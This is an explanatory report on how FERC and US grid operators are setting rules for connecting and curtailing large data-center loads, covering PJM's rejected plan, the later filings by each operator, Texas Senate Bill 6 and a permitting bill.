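PJM expects its peak demand to grow by about 32 GW from 2024 to 2030, with roughly 30 GW of that coming from data centers. Its market monitor wanted a queue that would keep large loads from starting up until there was enough generation and transmission to serve them. FERC denied the monitor's complaint in March 2026, according to RTO Insider's *FERC Denies IMM Complaint*. PJM's board preferred to let the loads connect but require them to either bring their own capacity or accept curtailment at PJM's request.

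PJM twice reversed its position on making the cuts compulsory. On 30 June, PJM (2026) replaced the compulsory cuts with a registry of large loads and voluntary commitments, after stakeholders questioned its legal authority. A month later, PJM's *Board Decisional Letter on Critical Issue Fast Path* (2026) restored the requirement in a different form, under which PJM would oblige electric distributors, the companies that deliver power to customers, to apply it to new large loads. PJM renamed the plan Interim Resource Adequacy Service and filed it with FERC on 13 August.

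The plan would have worked roughly as follows:

1. A new large load that brought enough new generating capacity would get ordinary service. So would one whose needs PJM covered through a special purchase of capacity.
2. Any other new large load could still connect, but starting with the auction for 2029/30, PJM would leave it out when calculating how much capacity to buy, according to the American Public Power Association.
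3. If the region ran short of power in extreme conditions, these loads would have to cut back before other customers.
4. They would receive compensation for the cuts unless they waived it, and states and local utilities would decide how to divide the cost among customers in the affected areas.

The second step could have saved other customers a lot of money, because new campuses without their own supply would not have pushed up the auction price. But nobody would then have bought capacity for those campuses, so PJM needed to be sure it could cut their demand.

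On 9 October, FERC rejected most of the plan, including the interim service and the rules for loads that bring their own capacity. Howland (2026) reported in *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan* that FERC found the plan intruded on state jurisdiction and appeared to be discriminatory. FERC accepted two small parts, according to *Strike Two* (2026) in Marcellus Drilling News, a gas industry publication.

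The finding on state authority follows the division FERC set in June between federal and state powers. States normally regulate the service a utility sells its retail customers, and that service includes the order in which the utility cuts them off. PJM tried to avoid intruding on state authority by having distributors cut off the customers, but PJM would still have decided which retail customers lost power first.

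The discrimination problem is less clear-cut. The Federal Power Act allows different treatment when customers' circumstances differ enough to justify it. Suppose two 200 MW data centers are on the same street, one opened in 2025 and the other due to open in 2029. On a freezing morning they put the same demand on the grid, but PJM's plan would cut power only to the newer one, unless it had brought its own supply. PJM could reply that the newer data center arrived when the region was already short of capacity. But a shortage can also come from old plants closing or new ones opening late, which the newer customer didn't cause.

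A better justification for treating new loads differently might resolve the second objection, but not the first. FERC had also frozen PJM's special capacity purchase about ten days before the ruling, Marcellus Drilling News reported, so one way for a campus to avoid the cuts was already in doubt.

### Choosing to be interruptible

Under PJM's plan, a new campus would have had to bring new capacity to get the firm service that existing customers receive without finding a power plant. PJM could argue that this still gave developers a choice, since a campus that brought capacity would avoid the cuts. In a voluntary arrangement, however, the campus can still get firm service without bringing capacity, although it may have to wait years for it, or it can accept cuts in return for something it values more.

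Developers apply for SPP's conditional service for large loads, which FERC approved in June 2026, because they want to connect earlier. On a cold night, the result may be the same as under PJM's plan, with a data center campus cutting its power use while nearby homes keep their power. The legal difference is whether the customer chose a service with those terms or the grid operator changed the terms of retail service.

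| Who sets the limit | Example | What the campus gets | Legal position |
|---|---|---|---|
| The campus, by choosing a service | SPP's conditional service | An earlier connection | FERC approved it |
| The grid operator | PJM's interim service | A connection without bringing its own supply | FERC rejected it |
| The state | Texas's 2025 law on large loads | A connection to the Texas grid | The state has authority over retail service |

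Texas law requires new loads of 75 MW or more to have equipment that lets the utility cut their power during emergencies in which the grid operator orders blackouts. Texas could act alone, but PJM covers all or part of 13 states and the District of Columbia, so similar rules there would need action by many legislatures or commissions. If Virginia required data centers to accept power cuts and Ohio didn't, developers might build more in Ohio, and the two states would still share a regional shortage.

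### What the parties want

State regulators want to keep control of retail service, and the October ruling largely let them. It also left them with the problem PJM was trying to solve. SEJ's *FERC Nixes PJM Grid's Plan To Cut Power To Data Centers* (2026) describes the issue as now largely up to the states. If a state protects its authority but sets no conditions for large loads, its households will have to share any shortage with the new data centers.

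Data center companies mostly want speed and predictable rules. FERC's June order cited Microsoft's comments among the complaints about study timelines and delays. A clear tariff would help these companies even if they offered no flexibility. OpenAI also wants utilities to count flexibility, but it has asked for incentives rather than a requirement, which fits SPP's approach better than PJM's.

Utilities have less reason to welcome a uniform process, because many of them run the studies now. FERC said it didn't want to change how PJM and its transmission owners divide that responsibility. The transmission owners also pointed out that many data centers draw much less power when they first open than after they expand. A contract that promises a fixed cut could therefore deliver little in the early years. But some utilities also want clearer rules. Old Dominion Electric Cooperative, which supplies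 local cooperatives, was among those that raised concerns about the study process.

Consumer advocates are most concerned about who pays. A guarantee that campuses will cut their power first would protect households from blackouts, but the five-state group also wants FERC to address the cost of the wires. The Energy Department has a related concern about power plants. In a rare FERC filing in October, it pressed PJM to track whether large projects open, shrink or get canceled, so that the customers responsible for new generation pay for it (Howland, 2026, *DOE presses PJM on ratepayer protections from large load costs*).

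### The permitting bill

Congress has now entered the dispute with the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (BAAJA), which would mainly speed up federal permits for energy projects and other infrastructure. Two Democratic and two Republican senators introduced the bill in September 2026, and the Senate passed it 62–33 on 19 November, according to *What BAAJA bill means for data centers* (Edwards, 2026). By 2 December, the House had also approved it and Congress had sent it to President Trump, according to *Congress Approves Bipartisan Energy Permitting Bill, Sends Measure to Trump* (Patel, 2026).

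Geman wrote in early November, before the Senate vote, that the bill would explicitly let states require data centers to accept limits on their power use as a condition of grid service. The final wording may differ. States already regulate the terms of retail service, so the clause would mainly remove doubt. It would give a state a much stronger answer if a campus with FERC-approved transmission service argued that a state limit conflicts with federal rules. But the clause as Geman described it gives this power to states, so it wouldn't revive PJM's plan.

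Edwards reports that the bill would direct federal regulators to make large data centers pay for their electricity and the grid upgrades they need. States could use the revenue to lower other customers' rates, and utilities would have to report their sales to data centers separately. The office of Senator Martin Heinrich, one of the bill's sponsors, cites an estimate by the consulting firm Grid Strategies that data centers could contribute about $55 billion to transmission costs over ten years, about $35 billion more than under current policy.

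Opponents fear that the bill will accelerate the data center boom (Lavelle, 2026, *Data center impact hotly contested in federal permitting fight*). Some Democrats also objected to its changes to environmental law and to state and tribal authority, while others thought they couldn't get a better deal under a Republican president (DiGangi, 2026, *Permitting reform bill heads to House as Democratic divisions persist*).

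If the bill becomes law with the clause Geman described, a state could require every new campus to accept cuts like the ones OpenAI negotiated in Georgia. It could also set terms that are secret in the Georgia contract, such as the notice period and the number of hours a year. That would weaken OpenAI's bargaining position, because it could no longer ask for a reward for flexibility that every campus had to provide.

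## What grid operators now propose for flexible data centers

In October 2026 FERC rejected PJM's plan to make new campuses accept power cuts. By 19 November, PJM and the five other grid operators under FERC's authority had all filed new rules for large loads. At least five of the six sets include a service for customers who choose to accept cuts.

Patel (2026), in *Five Grid Operators Respond to FERC With Distinct Plans for Large-Load Integration*, counts only five operators because SPP had a later deadline. SPP filed on 18 and 19 November, according to Gayed (2026) in *Six Grid Operators Answered FERC on Data Centers. Now Comes the Bill*. Gayed writes an investor newsletter and draws on an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight. His figure for New England matches the grid operator's own, but his figures for SPP, MISO and New York are less certain.

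The operators' November filings are proposals until FERC accepts them. SPP's service for flexible loads is already in force, and Texas has its own law.

### PJM's combined one-year study

PJM now studies new power plants and transmission service for large loads in separate processes, which can lead to upgrades that aren't needed once both the plant and the load are built. For example, the lines serving an area with little other demand might safely carry 500 MW in or out. One developer proposes a 1,000 MW campus there, and another proposes an 800 MW gas plant next to it. A study of the plant alone shows 800 MW flowing out over lines that can carry 500 MW. A study of the campus alone shows 1,000 MW flowing in. Either result would require an upgrade, but if both projects are built, the campus uses the plant's output and imports only 200 MW.

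The grid still has to cope if the plant fails. The campus would then need 1,000 MW from the grid, so the upgrade would be necessary unless the campus could quickly cut its demand by 500 MW. Engineers could see this in a combined study, but they would also have to trust that the campus would make the cut.

PJM's proposal, Fast Energization, would study power plants and large loads together and cut the expected interconnection process from two years to one, according to *PJM Plan Would Cut Interconnection Process Time in Half* (2026), an article on the operator's news site, PJM Inside Lines. Developers would first get quick screening results, then decide whether to meet stricter and earlier financial and readiness requirements than today's. This should remove some speculative projects before the main study and save time, because engineers often have to redo their work when a project drops out.

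The new process wouldn't start until late 2027, and the first projects wouldn't finish it until 2029, according to Marcellus Drilling News' *PJM Fast Energization* (2026). Georgia Power expects to be supplying OpenAI's Effingham campus by then. A campus that needs a new line would still have to wait for it or use non-firm service in the meantime.

PJM proposes to show states what transmission upgrades for data centers cost, so that the states could bill the data centers for them. Protection for other customers would still depend on each state.

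### PJM's services and its five-minute rule

Gayed reports that PJM now proposes to offer any qualifying large load the three services that FERC told it to create for shared sites. A campus could take interim service until its upgrades are finished, firm service up to a set number of megawatts, or non-firm service, which carries no capacity charge in the version for shared sites. Mondaq's *FERC Orders PJM to Revise Tariff to Accommodate Co-Located Load Arrangement* illustrates the firm service with a 1,000 MW load that has 900 MW of generation on site, buys only 100 MW from the grid, and needs protective equipment to keep it from drawing more.

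Customers on these services would have to cut their use within five minutes of PJM's call, according to Gayed. That response time suits a line failure, and EPRI's two fastest Flex MOSAIC classes also require it. A campus that needs a day's notice to rearrange its computing wouldn't qualify unless it had batteries or generators to supply power in the meantime.

PJM would suspend a campus's non-firm service for 120 days after one missed call and end it after a second. For example, a campus with 1,000 MW on non-firm service and computing worth $5,000 per MWh would keep $20 million of computing by ignoring a four-hour call. If PJM then suspended the service for 120 days, the campus would lose 2.88 million MWh, or $14.4 billion of computing. Ignoring the call would lose money on average even if the chance of suspension were only one in 500.

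Being shut off for four months over one missed call is a much stronger incentive than forfeiting a year of demand response payments. PJM (2026) argued in April, in the case on shared sites, that financial penalties alone weren't enough because large loads were growing so fast. It is unclear whether PJM would really shut off a gigawatt of computing for that long, and the penalty will be much less effective if developers doubt it.

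PJM's rules also limit how much a campus can gain from its own generators. Customers could previously subtract any amount of on-site generation from their demand, which lowered their transmission charges. In June, FERC accepted a 50 MW threshold for this practice, according to the National Law Review. On-site backup power doesn't count toward the threshold.

### A price trigger in New England

ISO New England (ISO-NE), the region's grid operator, filed its proposal jointly with transmission owners and market participants. It would apply to new customers that connect above 60 kV and have a peak demand of at least 50 MW at one site. They would pay a $50,000 application fee and a $150,000 study deposit, and the study would normally take 90 days, or longer for more complex cases, according to Headwaters Wire's *ISO New England files FERC proposal for large loads like data centers* (2026). The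 process would start on 1 June 2027.

A campus could choose firm, interim or non-firm service. Interim service would last up to seven years, or until the network upgrades were finished if that took longer. If a campus chose interim or non-firm service, the grid operator would cut some or all of its demand whenever the local price of power rose above $250 per MWh.

The local price is roughly

local price = regional cost of energy + cost of crowded lines + cost of losses.

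On an ordinary day, the price near the campus might be $60 per MWh. On a very cold evening, the operator might need a nearby plant that costs $400 per MWh to supply the last 300 MW. With a $250 trigger, the operator's software would leave that plant off and cut the campus's power use by 300 MW, while the rest of the campus kept running.

The local price includes the cost of crowded lines, so one price trigger covers both a regional shortage and a local bottleneck. Brancucci and colleagues wanted separate commitments for the two. A price trigger is simpler to run, but the campus operator can't know in advance how often the campus will have to cut its use of grid power. New England's prices exceed $250 in only about 1 percent of hours, or 88 hours a year. That could change as more data centers connect, and the hours may come close together. If 60 of them fell in one cold week, a four-hour battery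 would help little.

ISO-NE would also exclude interim and non-firm loads from the amount of capacity the region must secure, much as PJM's rejected plan would have done. This could be the most valuable part of the proposal for households, as long as cuts to these loads work in a shortage.

To get firm service, the campus would have to bring new generating capacity and wait for its upgrades. The proposal resembles the plan FERC rejected in October, except that the customer chooses a transmission service and the operator cuts its power through the wholesale market. It's unclear whether FERC will think those differences are enough. Talks about the capacity requirement will continue in 2027.

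### MISO, New York and California

MISO, which covers much of the Midwest and part of the South, has had the fastest data center growth of any region, with capacity increasing by 43 percent a year since 2020, according to the law firm Day Pitney. Gayed reports that MISO would cut non-firm large loads when the price exceeds $100 per MWh. At the same site, this trigger would lead to cuts at least as often as New England's $250 trigger.

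MISO would also charge a nonrefundable application fee of $250,000, which is only about $78 per megawatt for a 3,200 MW campus. Developers would have to pay for the upgrades made for them even if they never built the site, which is a more serious deterrent. This would protect other customers from those costs, provided the developer could pay.

In August, MISO proposed technical requirements for large loads, including limits on how fast they change their demand, Utility Dive reported. In October, it proposed a fast-track, 120-day study for loads above 200 MW that come with new generation in the same zone, usually a single state, according to *MISO proposes fast-track large load, generation study process* (Howland, 2026). A flexible data center without new generation wouldn't qualify for the fast track.

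New York's operator, NYISO, would cut non-firm large loads at $200 per MWh, Gayed reports. In July, NYISO expected to file planning and market reforms around March 2027, according to a Day Pitney summary, so the November proposal may not be its last.

California's operator, CAISO, filed on the same day as PJM, MISO and NYISO. Gayed doesn't include it among the markets with an explicit price trigger. CAISO doesn't sell the traditional transmission services that other operators do, as Day Pitney notes, so it can't simply add a non-firm version of one. The ramp limits in its June draft would make cuts in a campus's demand safer for the grid but give the campus nothing in return.

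### SPP's conditional service

Day Pitney describes SPP as the furthest ahead of the six. In January 2026, FERC approved SPP's study process for "high impact large loads". The process covers customers of at least 50 MW on higher-voltage lines, or at least 10 MW on lower-voltage ones, and SPP aims to finish studies in about 90 days.

In June, FERC approved SPP's conditional transmission service for large loads (Howland, 2026, *FERC approves SPP non-firm, large-load transmission service*). The service helps large loads connect quickly but lets SPP cut their power when the grid is strained. It took effect on 1 July, and a campus can use it for up to seven years.

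According to Climate Solutions Law, SPP was already planning that month to clarify the order in which it commits power plants and to set a minimum speed for cuts. It was also developing a service for loads that respond to prices.

SPP's November package covers three dockets. Gayed says non-firm loads would be cut automatically when the wholesale price reaches $25 per MWh. Prices often exceed that on ordinary afternoons, so the cuts could apply for thousands of hours a year. A bitcoin miner might accept this, but few AI companies would. The trigger may apply only to the new price-responsive service, not to the conditional service FERC approved, although Gayed's summary doesn't distinguish between them.

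The package would also cap what the region pays for a large load's upgrades at $500,000 per megawatt or $25 million, whichever is less. The $25 million cap would apply to every customer above 50 MW. If a 3,200 MW campus needed $400 million of upgrades, the region would pay $25 million and the campus would presumably owe the other $375 million. In that case, the campus would save a lot of money if a promised cut in its power use made some of the upgrades unnecessary.

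### Texas and Senate Bill 6

FERC left ERCOT out of its June orders, as Latitude Media noted in *FERC to grid operators connect large loads to transmission faster*. Texas had enacted Senate Bill 6 a year earlier, in June 2025. The law generally applies to new loads of 75 MW or more.

The best-known provision covers the worst emergencies, when ERCOT orders utilities to black out some customers to keep the grid from failing. Utilities have usually switched off neighborhood circuits in rotation, while big customers on the high-voltage system often kept their power. Large loads that connect after 2025 must have equipment that lets the utility cut them off too. If ERCOT orders a 2,000 MW cut and new data centers account for 1,000 MW of it, half as many other customers lose power.

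The law provides for two other kinds of cuts. In an emergency, ERCOT can direct a campus to run its backup generators or use less power, if those generators can cover at least half its demand. ERCOT must also create a paid service in which large loads compete to offer cuts before an expected emergency. Unlike the emergency disconnection, this service is voluntary.

Senate Bill 6 also targets speculative connection requests. Developers must pay at least $100,000 for the initial study and disclose whether they have a similar request elsewhere in Texas that could lead them to drop this one. The Public Utility Commission of Texas writes the detailed rules, and in 2025 it opened separate projects on connection standards, demand forecasts and the paid service. The law is in force, but what a campus must do in practice depends on those rules and on ERCOT's procedures.

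A Texas campus can already volunteer for more frequent power cuts. ERCOT lets large loads register as controllable resources, and its software adjusts their power use every few minutes according to the most each customer offers to pay for power. A campus with valuable computing can offer a high price.

### The designs compared

A dash means that Gayed, Day Pitney and the operators' summaries don't give the term.

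| Operator | Size threshold | Study time | When a flexible load must cut | Effect on costs | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PJM | 50 MW suggested by FERC | One year, together with generation | Within 5 minutes of a call | No capacity charge on non-firm service | Proposed |
| ISO-NE | 50 MW | 90 days | Price above $250/MWh | Region buys no capacity for interim or non-firm loads | Proposed |
| MISO | 200 MW for the joint study | 120 days for the joint study | Price above $100/MWh | Customer pays for upgrades even if it never builds | Proposed |
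| NYISO | – | – | Price above $200/MWh | – | Proposed |
| CAISO | – | – | – | – | Proposed |
| SPP, conditional service | 50 MW, or 10 MW at lower voltage | About 90 days | When the grid is tight | Depends on the upgrades needed | In force |
| SPP, November changes | – | – | Price above $25/MWh | Regional share of upgrades capped at $25 million | Proposed |
| ERCOT | 75 MW | Depends on state rules | When ERCOT orders blackouts | No capacity market, so no capacity charge | Law in force |

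PJM's penalties for missing a call to reduce power use are also only proposed. In Texas, a campus can't easily refuse an emergency cut because the utility can disconnect it.

### A 3,200 MW campus that can cut 1,000 MW

OpenAI's Georgia campus isn't in any of these regions. A campus with the same numbers would fare very differently in each. No operator has assessed such a campus, so the estimates here are inferred from the approved and proposed terms.

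The campus can safely put only 1,000 MW on a non-firm service, because that is all it has offered to cut. It needs firm service for the other 2,200 MW. While it waits for upgrades, the most it can run is roughly

early demand = firm power available + 1,000 MW,

as long as the lines can carry that much when nothing has failed. If the site has 600 MW of firm power available, the campus can open at 1,600 MW instead of 600 MW. It can't reach full size until 2,200 MW of firm power is available, which few sites are likely to have without new lines.

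The campus would probably connect soonest in SPP, the only one of the six regions where it could apply now for this kind of non-firm service without relying on November's proposals. PJM's and New England's interim services would offer similar help if FERC accepts them. In New England, though, the campus would also have to bring new capacity for its 2,200 MW of firm demand, and the region's summer peak is only about 25,000 MW.

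Opening a year early would be worth far more to the campus than avoiding capacity charges. Running 1,000 MW a year sooner would earn about $3.6 billion before interest, taxes and depreciation, based on the revenue and margin that Brancucci and colleagues assume. Avoiding capacity charges on 1,000 MW, which the campus might be able to do in PJM and New England, would save about $110 million a year at an illustrative price of $300 per megawatt-day.

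The campus would lose 88,000 MWh in 88 hours of full cuts. At the earlier estimate of $900 per MWh for idle equipment, that comes to $79 million, less than the capacity saving, which alone would justify the cuts. If the computing would have earned $5,000 per MWh, the loss would be $440 million. The campus would then accept non-firm service to open early, but probably not just to save on capacity, unless it had batteries or generators to keep the computers running.

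Texas could also be cheaper for a data center that can cut its demand at peak times. The state has traditionally divided transmission costs among customers according to their demand during the system's busiest 15 minutes in each month from June to September. A campus that cut 1,000 MW in all four periods could avoid about $70 million a year, at an illustrative $70,000 per megawatt, but other customers would have to pay that amount instead. Senate Bill 6 requires the state commission to review this method by the end of 2026, so the saving may not last.

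In several cases the campus would gain little or nothing from its offer:

- In Texas, every new campus must accept disconnection in a blackout emergency, so OpenAI couldn't ask for a reward for it.
- In MISO, the 1,000 MW wouldn't get the campus into the 120-day study without new generation.
- In PJM, it would earn no access to the new services if the campus needed more than five minutes to respond.
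- In California, there is no clear benefit in the known terms.

At SPP's ramp limit of 20 MW a minute, a planned cut of 1,000 MW would take 50 minutes. PJM's five-minute rule would require the same cut at 200 MW a minute, ten times as fast. OpenAI would need different software settings, and perhaps different batteries, for campuses in the two regions. If SPP sets a minimum speed for cuts, it will have to reconcile that minimum with its ramp limit.

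### Objections, and what FERC must decide

FERC usually gives the public about three weeks to comment on filings like these, so the first deadlines fell in early December. The main objections reported so far concern MISO's October proposal. Clean energy groups and states told FERC that the 120-day study lacks ratepayer protections and favors vertically integrated utilities over independent power producers (Howland, 2026, *Clean energy groups, states oppose MISO's large load-generation study plan*). A utility that owns plants can pair a new plant with one of its own new customers, while an independent producer has to find a partner. PJM could face the same complaint if its combined study makes such pairs easier to approve.

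PJM asked for a 60-day comment period ending on 15 January 2027 and a decision within 120 days, by 16 March. It also said it would keep talking to stakeholders and might improve the proposal after filing.

FERC must decide whether each proposal is reasonable and whether it fixes the problems identified in June. The hardest decision may be whether to accept New England's requirement that new customers bring capacity to get firm service. If FERC accepts it, PJM could try again with a similar condition. If FERC rejects it, grid operators will have to find another way to keep new data centers from worsening a shortage, or leave the problem to the states.

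FERC also has to decide how far a grid operator may use a wholesale price to cut a retail customer's power. The campus's retail contract, which a state oversees, has to reflect the price trigger. A state that objected to PJM's October plan might accept this version because the campus chose it, but it could still want a say in who loses power first.

FERC can accept or reject a proposal, or ask for more information, but it generally can't rewrite one without the operator's consent. If it rejects one, it could still use its June cases to impose its own terms.
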